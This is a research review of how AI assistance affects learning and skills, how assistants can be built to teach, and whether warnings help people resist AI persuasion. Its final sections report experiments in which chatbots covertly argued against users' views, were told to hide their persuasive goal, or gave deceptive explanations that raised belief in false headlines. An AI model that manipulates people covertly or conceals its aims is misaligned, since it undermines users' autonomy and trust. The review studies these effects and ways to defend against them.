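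The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. (Shen and Tamkin call this 17%, but 4.15 out of 27 is 15%.) The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group also wasn't significantly faster on average.

The four people who had the assistant write all their code averaged 39% on the quiz, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. But these groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the second group may have scored higher because they were more curious to begin with.

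The quiz also came right after the tasks. People who used AI had learned less from about half an hour's work, but that is far from showing that regular AI use makes programmers worse at programming.

### When AI users learn more

Contractor and Reyes found the opposite effect. They asked 211 American undergraduates to spend up to 35 minutes learning about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and writing an essay on that topic. A randomly chosen half could use AI, and about two-thirds of those did. All the students then took a short test without AI, and another about a week later.

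| Average test score | Without AI access | With AI access |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after learning | 56.3% | 63.0% |
| A week later | 49.5% | 54.6% |

Both differences are about 0.27 standard deviations. A week later, the students who had been allowed to use AI also wrote clearer and more relevant essays without it.

Students with AI access were more likely to cheat on the first test, so some of their immediate gain may not be learning. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for at most about a third of that gain. Cheating is less of a concern for the second test, on which these students still had an advantage.

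This trial and Shen and Tamkin's both used GPT-4o, so the quality of the AI doesn't explain their different results. The instructions and pay might explain them. Shen and Tamkin told people to finish as fast as they could and paid a flat fee. Contractor and Reyes told students to study as they normally would for a college assignment, and paid them partly by how well they did. The material differed too. A student who reads a chatbot's explanation of carbon capture has learned something, but reading about errors in code is probably a poorer substitute for finding them.

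Other randomized trials tend to find gains in learning. Contractor and Reyes collected 22 estimates from 13 experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Only two of the other studies measured whether learning lasted, one after a day and one after a week, and both found gains of 0.41. The average offers only limited reassurance, because the estimates vary widely and many of the experiments used AI that researchers had adapted for teaching.

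*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no reliable differences by type of task, length of the trial or AI model, so none of these clearly explains the variation. These factors may not matter much, or the studies may have been too few and too varied to show that they do.

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), the largest study of ordinary AI use, followed 26,811 Chinese students in grades 7 to 12 for 30 months. After students started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and they finished their homework 30% faster, but within six months their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Scores also fell by 18% on high school entrance exams and by 24% on college entrance exams. The full loss took about two years to appear, so a week-long trial would miss it.

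But nobody assigned these students to use AI. Strömberg and colleagues compared changes in the scores of students who adopted AI at different times, which assumes that their scores would otherwise have moved in parallel. If a teenager who was losing interest in school started using AI and also did worse in exams, the decline would look like an effect of AI. According to The Decoder, a news site, students who used AI for up to an hour a week lost about 5%, while those who used it for five hours or more lost 30%. Harm from AI could explain this pattern, but so could the most disengaged students using AI most.

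Still, the pattern makes sense. Strömberg and colleagues found the losses mostly among the roughly 80% of users who seemed to be having AI do their homework, because they got high marks after spending very little time on it. Users who spent about as long on homework as other students lost little. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, AI didn't reduce the time students spent learning. Students with AI wrote less, read more and learned more.

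Evidence from ordinary schoolwork points the same way. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with an adaptive tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on problems that AI could easily solve, and later did worse on supervised questions about them.

So there is good evidence both that AI can stop people from learning and that it can help them learn. Because many students outside the laboratory use AI to save time, Contractor and Reyes themselves don't conclude that wider use will increase learning overall.

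### Have experts lost skills?

The most cited evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI to mark possible growths on the screen. The AI ran only on some dates, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

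In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations done without AI. The confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, so they had already acquired the skill.

Whether they lost any of it is much less clear, because there was no comparison group of doctors who never got the AI. Budzyń and colleagues discuss several other explanations:

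- The patients had changed. They were slightly younger in the second period, for instance, and older patients have more adenomas. The drop remained after adjustment for age and sex, but the patients may also have differed in ways that nobody recorded.
- The centres had become much busier. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed them to take more people off their waiting lists. Examinations went from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. The study had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.
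- Some of the fall may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to be followed by more ordinary ones. The centre with the highest detection rate, 39.7%, also had the largest drop.

The results for male and female doctors fit regression to the mean quite well. Before AI was introduced, the five women found adenomas in 37.5% of their examinations, compared with 25.2% for the 14 men. Afterwards, both groups were at 22.4%. The women did only about a quarter of the examinations but account for roughly two-thirds of the overall drop. It seems more likely that a few doctors had an unusually good autumn before AI was introduced than that AI harmed women's ability to detect adenomas five times as much as men's.

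Detection *with* the AI is also informative. It was 25.3%, which is still below the 28.4% from before the AI arrived, although that difference could be chance. In a meta-analysis of randomized trials, AI raised detection by about eight points. If the only thing that had changed was the doctors' performance without AI, one might expect the AI to have made up for more of it. A change in patients or workload would have lowered both figures. (So might deskilling, if the doctors had also stopped looking for growths that the AI missed.)

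Even if the AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to such a system become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it. If so, the doctors still had the skill but weren't using it, which is more plausible after 28 years of practice than forgetting in three months what an adenoma looks like.

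There is also evidence against deskilling. A journal editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls results from Okumura and colleagues on AI-assisted colonoscopy a "reassuring signal". Trattner mentions an experiment by Karny and colleagues in which people did better on a decision-making task with AI and no worse once it was removed, though the experiment didn't find that they had learned anything.

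Older kinds of automation can erode people's skills. Trattner cites research on airline pilots, whose rarely practised skills decline in automated cockpits. The decline is greatest in mental skills such as navigating and remembering procedures, which are closer to judging a claim than handling the controls is. So years of AI use could probably sometimes cause a similar loss, but no study able to rule out the main alternative explanations has yet shown this.

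### Having a skill and not using it

The evidence that people stop using skills they have ranges from randomized experiments to surveys. The strongest is from Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), whose paper *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first two, people solved fraction problems either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems to solve alone. They could skip any problem without penalty.

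In Liu and colleagues' first experiment, people whose AI was taken away solved 57% of the last problems and skipped 20%, while people who never had it solved 73% and skipped 11%. These gaps exaggerate the harm, because the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and the AI made it easy to solve three. They dropped 41 of the 163 people in the control group but only six of the 191 in the AI group, so more of the weak students stayed in the AI group.

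The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The gap shrank to six points (71% against 77%) but was still statistically significant, while the difference in skipping (10% against 7%) was not.

Liu and colleagues present their results as causal evidence of deskilling, but ten minutes is too short for adults to forget how to do fractions. The control group had just practised on eleven problems, so some of the gap is probably due to warm-up that the AI group missed. The rest may be because the AI group lost patience. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as the control group. Again, people chose how to use the AI, so this difference may reflect the people rather than how they used it, although the groups had done about equally well on the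 first test.

The third experiment used reading passages from practice material for the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The Decoder reports that, once again, people who had lost access to the AI answered fewer questions correctly and skipped more. People's reading improves little in ten minutes of practice, so a drop in effort explains this result better than a missed chance to learn. Of the tasks tested, this one is also the most like judging a news story.

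There are two reasons for caution. First, Liu and colleagues paid everyone the same however they did, so the experiments don't show whether people would have recovered if something had been at stake. Second, they only asked people not to use other AI. When Shen and Tamkin did the same in a pilot study, about 35% of the people without an assistant used AI anyway. If people in Liu and colleagues' control group used their own chatbots from the start, the group's final scores would be too high.

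Surveys suggest that something similar happens at work, but they can't establish it. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked 319 people to describe how they used AI in their jobs and collected 936 examples. According to the magazine Campus Technology (2025), people with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people with more confidence in themselves reported more. The survey relied on people's own accounts of their effort and didn't test what they could do. Someone who checks less because the AI is reliable at a task may also be making a sensible choice.

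Lee and colleagues also found that workers' critical thinking shifted towards verifying information and fitting the AI's answers into their work. People need to verify information to resist misinformation, and some of these workers may now get more practice at it than they did before.

Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed 666 people and found that those who used AI more scored lower on critical thinking. According to *PAUSE*, the link was strongest among younger people and was statistically mediated by cognitive offloading, the habit of leaving mental work to a tool. Offloading could well be the cause, but people who dislike hard thinking also have more reason to use AI, and a survey taken at one time can't distinguish between the two explanations.

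The most famous study in this area is among the weakest. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. Those who used ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. One would expect roughly these results from people who had done less of the writing.

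The more worrying claim, which Kosmyna and colleagues call "cognitive debt", is that people who had used ChatGPT remained less engaged when they later wrote without it. But only 18 people took part in that last session, as *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) points out. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) also criticize the study's analysis of the brain recordings, inconsistencies in its results and its lack of transparency. The study offers little evidence of lasting change.

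### Does this apply to manipulation?

Fractions, code and adenomas differ from manipulation in ways that make some of these findings less worrying and others more so.

The most important difference is what the AI replaces. A student who has AI do their homework loses practice they would otherwise have had. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rumour might otherwise have just believed it or scrolled past, in which case they lose no practice by asking. The trials that compare AI with solitary practice therefore probably overstate the harm for most adults. They are more relevant to people who regularly check claims, such as journalists and moderators, and to teenagers whose teachers set them exercises in judging sources.

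People also learn less from practicing alone when they get no feedback. Liu and colleagues showed people the correct solution after every mistake, and faulty code usually fails to run. But people who fall for a manipulative message seldom find out, so they may repeat the mistake for years and grow more confident in it. An AI that points out the mistake could give them feedback they would rarely get otherwise, so AI has more to offer here than in mathematics.

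The same lack of feedback makes any loss harder to notice. People who are getting worse at spotting manipulation have no equivalent of the exam that shows a student they have learned too little. Colonoscopy is the closest comparison in this respect, because doctors get no signal at the time when they miss a growth. However, the colonoscopy research has one of the weakest study designs.

Unlike adenomas, manipulators also adapt. Suppose someone reliably notices seven out of ten tricks. They would score 70% on a test that used all ten equally, but a scammer who can try several approaches will soon find one of the other three. If the person forgets how to spot one of the seven, their score falls to 60%, but that scammer could already deceive them. The same loss could matter a great deal against a less persistent scammer. Average scores are therefore a poor measure of how much protection people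 have lost. New tricks also replace old ones, so a person who stops paying attention to them can fall behind without forgetting anything.

Of the three problems, not using a skill seems the most likely to carry over to manipulation. Much of people's vulnerability already comes from inattention. In one of the meta-analyses of prebunking, paying people for correct answers improved their discernment. Everyone in Liu and colleagues' experiments could also see that there was a problem to solve, whereas manipulative messages aren't labelled as manipulative. Something has to make people suspicious of a message before they can judge it, or even ask an AI about it.

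A chatbot that responds only when asked still leaves people to notice when something is wrong, so they keep practising at least that part of the skill. An assistant that screens everything automatically would remove that practice. Nobody has tested whether people would then become worse at noticing, but the research on pilots gives some reason to expect it.

There is little direct evidence on misinformation, and neither Rani and colleagues nor Jaidka and colleagues established a lasting loss. Lasting damage to judgment looks unlikely for adults who occasionally use a chatbot to check claims. The risk is greater for teenagers because they are still learning how to judge what they read, and the Chinese results suggest that the harm from skipping that work could take two years to appear.

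## What makes an AI helper teach instead of replace?

The same chatbot can do people's thinking for them or get them to do more of it. Contractor and Reyes, whose students learned more with AI than without it, also read the students' conversations with ChatGPT. Of the students who used AI, 61% worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations. Another 9% had it do the work, and 27% did both. Students who had it do the work handed in better essays than students without AI, but that advantage was gone a week later, when everyone wrote alone. Those who had asked for explanations still did better on the test. This evidence is only suggestive, because the 9% is about seven students and the students chose for themselves how to use AI.

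A designer can make that choice for the user, by building an assistant that explains and asks instead of one that delivers.

### One headline, two assistants

Suppose Maya sees the headline "Banned pesticide found in town's tap water" above a photo of brown water running into a sink. The water company did find the pesticide, but in one sample out of 40 and at a hundredth of the safety limit. The brown water in the photo came from a burst pipe somewhere else.

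Maya first asks an answering assistant whether it is true. The assistant says the headline is misleading, gives the figures and explains where the photo comes from. In this exchange, Maya practises noticing that something needs checking. She then asks whether she can drink the water, and the assistant says she can, which gives her very little practice.

A teaching assistant would handle the same headline differently:

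| Turn | What the assistant does | What Maya practises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks how likely the headline is to be true, and why she thinks so | Committing to a judgment and noticing what it rests on (mostly the photo) |
| 2 | Asks who would have measured the water | Choosing a source |
| 3 | Hints, when she gets stuck, that "found" doesn't tell her how much | Spotting what a true statement leaves out |
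| 4 | Asks her to look up the amount and the safety limit | Reading evidence and comparing numbers |
| 5 | Gives its own verdict and compares it with her first judgment | Finding the mistake in her own reasoning |
| A week later | Shows her a headline about lead in toys, with no hints | Doing all of this alone |

Either way, Maya finds out that the water is safe. The answering assistant takes a minute and the teaching one perhaps ten, so if she is about to mix a bottle for a baby, she should use the first. The longer conversation is worth her time only if it helps her with the next headline, and the evidence for that differs a lot across the table's rows.

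### Questions instead of explanations

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, asked 204 people to judge whether arguments on divisive subjects were logically valid. Some got no help, some got an AI's explanation of what was right or wrong with the argument, and some got the same information phrased as a question. In an example from Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you*, the argument was that violent video games cause aggression because a player had stabbed someone after losing a game. The AI's question was whether one aggressive player means that anyone who plays will become aggressive.

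MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* reports that people who got questions from an AI were better at recognizing flawed arguments than people who got explanations or no help. They also wanted more information before making up their minds.

That is a good result for such a small change in wording, but it is an effect *with* the AI, since people had the question in front of them while they judged. The reported gain is also for flawed arguments. A question like the one about video games makes it fairly obvious that there is a flaw, so people who had learned to distrust any argument that came with a question would do well on the flawed ones too. The AI in the experiment was also always right, and a question based on a mistaken analysis could lead people to find faults that aren't there.

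Rani and colleagues offer some evidence on how people do once the AI is gone. They had a language model label their chatbot's conversations for 21 tactics, then checked which tactics correlated with accuracy on fake news. These correlations are exploratory; 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Guided questions correlated with better accuracy before people used the AI in each session (0.46), and giving away the answer at the start correlated with worse accuracy (−0.31). While people were using the AI, guided questions correlated with slightly lower accuracy (−0.18, not significant), but the correlation was positive again straight afterwards, when people judged new items alone (0.29).

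Rani and colleagues read this as a trade-off, in which questions slow people down during the conversation but help them later. That may be true, but the correlations for accuracy before AI use have a simpler explanation, in which people's accuracy shaped the conversation rather than the reverse. The chatbot was instructed to argue with people who had judged an item wrongly and to support those who had judged it correctly. It was therefore more likely to give the answer right away to someone who was wrong, and had more room to ask questions of someone who was right.

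The numbers behind the correlations are also small. The reported percentages imply just 48 data points, and in only eight of them did the chatbot ask no guided questions. With 21 tactics and three measures of accuracy, there could be up to 63 correlations, of which about three would look significant by chance. (One of the other findings was that asking people how confident they were went with much worse accuracy afterwards, at −0.42. It would be a mistake to drop the question from a lesson on that basis.)

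The better test of questioning is the randomized trial by Jaidka and colleagues, whose chatbot asked a question at each of five steps. The chatbot group had no significant advantage a week later. One reason may be that people didn't answer many of the questions. Nearly everyone in the group sent at least one message, but the average was only 3.4 messages per conversation (12,912 messages in 3,823 conversations), so many people must have left before the fifth step. The script also gave everyone the same questions in the same order, whether or not they already knew how to check a source.

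### Deciding before the AI does

An assistant can also require people to give their own answer before they see its answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this design and two related ones, which they call cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt the habit of accepting the AI's suggestions. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, but on a quarter of the meals it overlooked the starchiest ingredient.

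In one forcing design, people had to choose first and could revise their choice after seeing the AI's. In another, they had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it.

| | No AI | AI with ordinary explanations | AI with a forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
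| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The 8% is alarming because people who could pick the right ingredient about half the time on their own almost never did so when the AI recommended a different one, even though it gave its reasons. The forcing designs recovered a little under half of that loss.

Overall accuracy didn't improve, though. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the figures imply that when it was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with ordinary explanations and about 67% with a forcing design. So part of the benefit may have come from people trusting the AI less in general, even when it was right. The three forcing designs also didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that choosing first works better than a button or a pause.

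Buçinca and colleagues didn't test what people could do afterwards without the AI. In a later study by Rani and colleagues, participants judged every item before discussing it with the chatbot, yet showed no lasting improvement, so judging first evidently isn't enough for people to learn, though it may be necessary.

How the assistant uses the person's first judgment probably matters more. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) compared ordinary explanations with ones that contrasted the AI's reasoning with the answer a person would probably give. The contrasting explanations improved people's decision-making skills without making their decisions less accurate. The AI in that study had to predict the person's answer, but an assistant that has asked for a first judgment already knows it. It can explain to Maya that she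 was right to distrust the photo but wrong to conclude that nobody had found any pesticide.

*Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) points in a similar direction. Over five weeks, it varied what students learning therapeutic skills did after each practice conversation. They rated the practice 1.29 points more useful, on a seven-point scale, when they got AI feedback and reflected on one thing that had been said than when they reflected on the whole session without feedback. Neither the feedback nor the narrower reflection had a significant effect alone. The ratings cover only about half of the practices, and people can be wrong about what helps them. Still, it seems sensible to tie feedback to one decision instead of a whole performance.

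### Hints, and when to stop giving them

A tutor that gives hints has to know where the learner is stuck, and ordinary chatbots are not very good at this by default. In *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o simulate conversations between a teacher and a student who defends a faulty argument. The teacher repeated what the student had said without adding anything in 60% of the conversations and never openly challenged the student in 53%. In 90%, it relied on a single strategy, recommending that the student consider the broader context and balanced perspectives.

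Their own system, LFTutor, first breaks down what the student has said into a claim, the evidence for it and the assumption that connects the two. Suppose a student argues that a candidate is unfit for office because a friend of the candidate was involved in scandals. The evidence is the friend's scandals, and the hidden assumption is that they reflect on the candidate. LFTutor then chooses its next move:

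1. If the student asks what is wrong with the argument, it explains.
2. If the claim has no evidence, it asks for some.
3. If nothing connects the evidence to the claim, it asks about the assumption.
4. If the argument is complete but faulty, it offers a counterargument.

It also keeps a list of the points they have disagreed on, so a student who repeats an argument has to come up with a new example.

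In tests with simulated students and with 20 people, LFTutor outperformed ordinary chatbots as a tutor. But the people rated the conversations, and their ratings don't show whether they learned to recognize fallacies. Shi and colleagues treat it as a fault if the tutor changes its position, because chatbots give in too easily to bad arguments. That works when the lesson starts from a text known to be faulty. But with a real headline, the student will sometimes be right, and a tutor that never concedes would then teach them to reject good arguments.

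The best evidence that hints matter comes from mathematics, where Bastani and colleagues found that a tutor that gave hints avoided the loss their ordinary chatbot caused. But students who used the tutor did no better than those who practised alone, perhaps because the hints were always available. Teachers deal with this by *fading*, or giving less help as the learner improves. Maya might get every question in the table the first time, only the first two the next time, and after that just the verdict.

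Fading is a standard idea in education, but none of the chatbot trials on misinformation described so far has tested it. Rani and colleagues' chatbot did change over the month, but in an unhelpful way. By their count of typical phrases, it questioned people less (down from 36% to about 26%), while its help remained just as available.

To gradually reduce its help, an assistant needs to test what the person can do without it by giving them some items to judge alone. These tests may also teach. *An Experimental Evaluation of an AI-Powered Interactive Learning Platform* (2025) tested Learn Your Way, a Google system that adds quizzes and other formats to textbook material. Students who used it averaged 9.2 on an immediate recall test, against 8.2 for those with an ordinary textbook, a gap of about half a standard deviation. All the Learn Your Way students used the quizzes, so the trial can't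 separate the effect of the quizzes from that of the system's other features. An assistant that people already use every day could easily space such tests out over weeks, with new headlines each time.

### When the friendly tutor is wrong

All of these designs keep people talking to the AI for longer, and conversation itself can make them less wary. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people who thought they were helping to test an AI health assistant. Each asked it one question and got a false answer, such as that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the answers more credible when the chatbot had a more conversational style.

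Liao and Sundar also varied whether people were warned about possible errors or could check for them. Some saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to click a button that checked the answer before continuing, some could choose whether to click it, and some had no such option. Trust fell only among people who clicked to check the answer, not among those who only saw the icon. When clicking was optional, nearly half did it.

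People who chose to click may already have been more sceptical, but that can't explain the results for people who were required to click. The verification tools restored some scepticism, but every answer was false, so the experiment can't show whether people became better at telling true answers from false ones. The button also did the checking for them, so it offers protection more than practice at checking.

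A tutor's explanations can also do harm. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change Their Beliefs*, a 2025 experiment with 589 people, found that deceptive AI explanations made people believe false headlines more than a wrong label with no explanation did. An assistant that teaches explains more than one that only answers, so its mistakes may be more convincing. Sending people to outside sources, as in Maya's fourth turn, would help because they could then discover the assistant's mistakes.

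### Will people put up with it?

A company that sells an assistant has a reason to build one that simply gives answers. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the more people trusted and liked a design, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. The average difference in liking was small, however. On a five-point scale, people rated their wish to use the system often at 3.78 with ordinary explanations and 3.62 with a forcing design, which was not a significant difference. They found the forcing designs significantly more complex. The strictest measure was whether people chose both the right ingredient to replace and the best replacement when the AI was wrong. On that measure, only people who enjoy hard thinking benefited significantly from the forcing designs.

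People are also poor judges of how much they are learning. Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which students preferred passive teaching and thought they learned more from it, but learned more from active work. Jaidka and colleagues cite a similar result with 894 people in the United States and India. Those who got political information from a chatbot felt they had learned more than those who got the same content as a list, but were worse at recognizing misinformation. A company that uses satisfaction ratings to improve its assistant could make it a worse teacher without noticing.

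Some users want to do more of the work themselves. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), one participant wanted to be able to see the answer, "but not from the beginning". Another complained of "unnecessary friction" because they couldn't answer the tool's questions as they went along. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Study Mode for ChatGPT*, students told Anthropic that they worried about "brain rot" if learning became too easy.

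AI companies have responded with separate study modes. OpenAI's study mode asks guiding questions instead of just giving the answer (Campus Technology, *New ChatGPT Study Mode Guides Students Through Questions*, 2025). Anthropic's Learning Mode for Claude and Google's Guided Learning for Gemini work similarly. OpenAI's mode launched as a set of instructions added to the ordinary model, which The Decoder warns may make its behaviour inconsistent.

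OpenAI tested two versions of study mode on more than 300 college students preparing for exams, and reported early results in *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026). In microeconomics, students with access to study mode scored about 15% higher than students who used Google Search and YouTube without AI. In neuroscience, the groups showed no clear difference, and technical problems had cut into some students' study time. Because the comparison group had no AI, the trial doesn't show that study mode's guiding questions helped. Contractor and Reyes found that ordinary ChatGPT also produced gains over a comparison group without AI. A trial comparing study mode with ordinary ChatGPT would be much more informative, and OpenAI is well placed to run one.

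Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on a longer trial, with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Teachers in half of the classes used Gemini's Guided Learning for two lessons a week over eight weeks, with pupils working in pairs. Their pupils improved by 0.26 standard deviations more than pupils in ordinary lessons, on tests that an outside firm wrote and administered. The margin of error is wide (0.03 to 0.49), and pupils who were already good at mathematics gained the most. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave direct solutions in only 2%. But the classes also got devices, work in pairs and lessons planned around both, so the questions may explain only part of the gain.

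The trial's figures on use may be more relevant to misinformation than its test scores. About 69% of the pupils completed the 12 hours the researchers asked for, and pupils tried to get a direct answer in only 5% of conversations. The researchers had expected much less use, because voluntary take-up of new educational tools is often around 5%. But the pupils had a teacher who introduced each lesson, put them in pairs and led a discussion afterwards. An adult reading the news alone has none of that support, and can get a direct answer by switching the assistant to its ordinary mode.

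So study modes will probably help most the people whose school or employer sets aside time for them. For everyone else, a single question before the answer might be a better compromise than a ten-minute lesson. Maya could take a few seconds to say what she thinks of the headline, and the assistant could then correct her reasoning along with the claim. Buçinca and colleagues' results suggest that even a light interruption can make people rely less on an AI when it is wrong. A company with millions of users could find out within months whether one question a day would also teach people anything.

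## Can people learn to resist persuasion by AI itself?

A persuasive chatbot is harder to resist than a misleading headline because it can answer objections. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in typed conversations about British policy. Relative to an unrelated chat, ordinary people moved their partner's opinion by 4.7 points on a 100-point scale, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite debaters (including four world champions) by 8.3, and AI by about 14. The debaters were still less persuasive than the AI after spending about eight hours studying it and practising against it. In another experiment, where people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7. AI's effect on policy opinions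 mostly faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to have these conversations, whereas Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion hidden in everyday use. In their study, 3,160 American voters used a custom-built chatbot. For one group, it argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) for eight weeks, whenever the subject fitted naturally. This shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which could be chance, although a finer scale showed a small effect. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21 points. Four in ten people in the covert group never received the arguments, and the rest usually got them as a brief aside. They also knew that they were in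 a study and might encounter persuasion. The danger therefore seems to lie mostly in sustained conversations about the subject itself.

### Labels that say "AI"

The simplest defence is to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. The European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to do this since August 2026.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told one group that the author was an expert AI model, another that it was a human policy expert, and a third nothing about the author. The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The difference in effect between the AI label and no label was close to zero, with a margin of error of just under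 two points either way.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) repeated the test with a live chatbot, which argued for one of 60 policies in chats with 1,500 British adults. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no notice that the content was AI-generated, and by 13.1 points among those who saw this notice on a card before the chat and on a banner throughout it.

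Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suspect that the label failed because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of participants in every group knew this afterwards, including those who had seen no label. But this can't be the whole explanation. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, only 31% of people without a label thought an AI had written the message, while 95% of those with the AI label believed the label. The label was therefore new information for many of them, yet they found the message just as convincing. Knowing an AI wrote an argument gives people no particular reason to doubt it, especially if the label calls the AI an expert.

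Knowing that they are talking to an AI might even make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which everyone chatted with a language model about questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, but some thought they were chatting with another participant. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, many people described an AI's position as fixed, which would leave little point in arguing with it. Tomaino gives no figures, and the effect may not be general, since experiments on conspiracy theories found that people changed their minds whether or not they knew they were talking to an AI. Still, labeling an AI without explaining its purpose could make people less resistant to it.

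### Disclosing the aim

A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw the same AI label along with a quotation from the chatbot's instructions. They could read which policy the chatbot would argue for, that it would use facts and evidence to persuade them, and that it was instructed not to reveal this goal. Their support for the policy rose by 6.3 points, half as much as among people who saw no notice.

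The researchers had presented every conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so people in all three groups could have guessed that the chatbot was not neutral. The third group also learned how it would try to persuade them and that it was supposed to hide the attempt. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two pieces of information, but an order to conceal something is probably a stronger reason to distrust a chatbot than its having an opinion.

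A warning can also work without revealing anything about the particular chatbot. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed either housing policy with GPT-4.1 or one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Some first read a few sentences explaining that someone can prompt a language model to persuade or manipulate, and that it may then emphasize one side of an issue. In the second experiment, some also learned which side the chatbot would argue for.

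DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tried making people distrust the AI on political grounds instead. Their 2,144 American participants all held an economic misconception, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, and ChatGPT tried to talk them out of it over three rounds of messages. Before the conversation, one group read that AI systems may have biases despite their developers' efforts. Another read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A third read the same and also saw facts and a photograph linking Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to that party.

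| What people learned before the conversation | Reduction in persuasion, compared with no notice | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is an AI | None measurable | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr |
| AI may have biases that its developers try to correct | None measurable | DiGiuseppe and Robison |
| The training data favours the other party | 23% | DiGiuseppe and Robison |
| The training data favours the other party, and the head of the company has ties to it | 28% | DiGiuseppe and Robison |
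| People can prompt an AI to persuade or manipulate | 46% | Orchinik and Rand |
| This chatbot has orders to persuade, and to hide it | 50% | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr |

Telling people which way the AI would try to persuade them did not measurably improve on a general warning. In the second experiment, people who got the general warning moved 3.2 points less than those who got no warning, and people who were also told the direction moved 3.5 points less. Orchinik and Rand's headline figure of 48% combines both versions of the warning.

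The warnings clearly help, but "about half" is a rough estimate. They reduced the change by about 2.1 points, while people without a warning changed by 8.4 points on average, which works out to a reduction of a quarter. The two averages may weight the experiments differently, and the 8.4 is very uncertain, with a margin of error from 0.5 to 16.3. The warnings' effect may also be larger than a quarter, because the chatbot mostly argued against people's starting position, and people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the second time, whatever happens in between. If some of the 8.4 points came from this and not from the chatbot, the warnings removed a larger share of the actual persuasion.

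The notices in the second and fifth rows of the table are both general, and neither gives a direction, but only the one that described a motive had an effect. The other described an honest shortcoming. This fits the idea that a persuader's intent matters to people but its identity doesn't.

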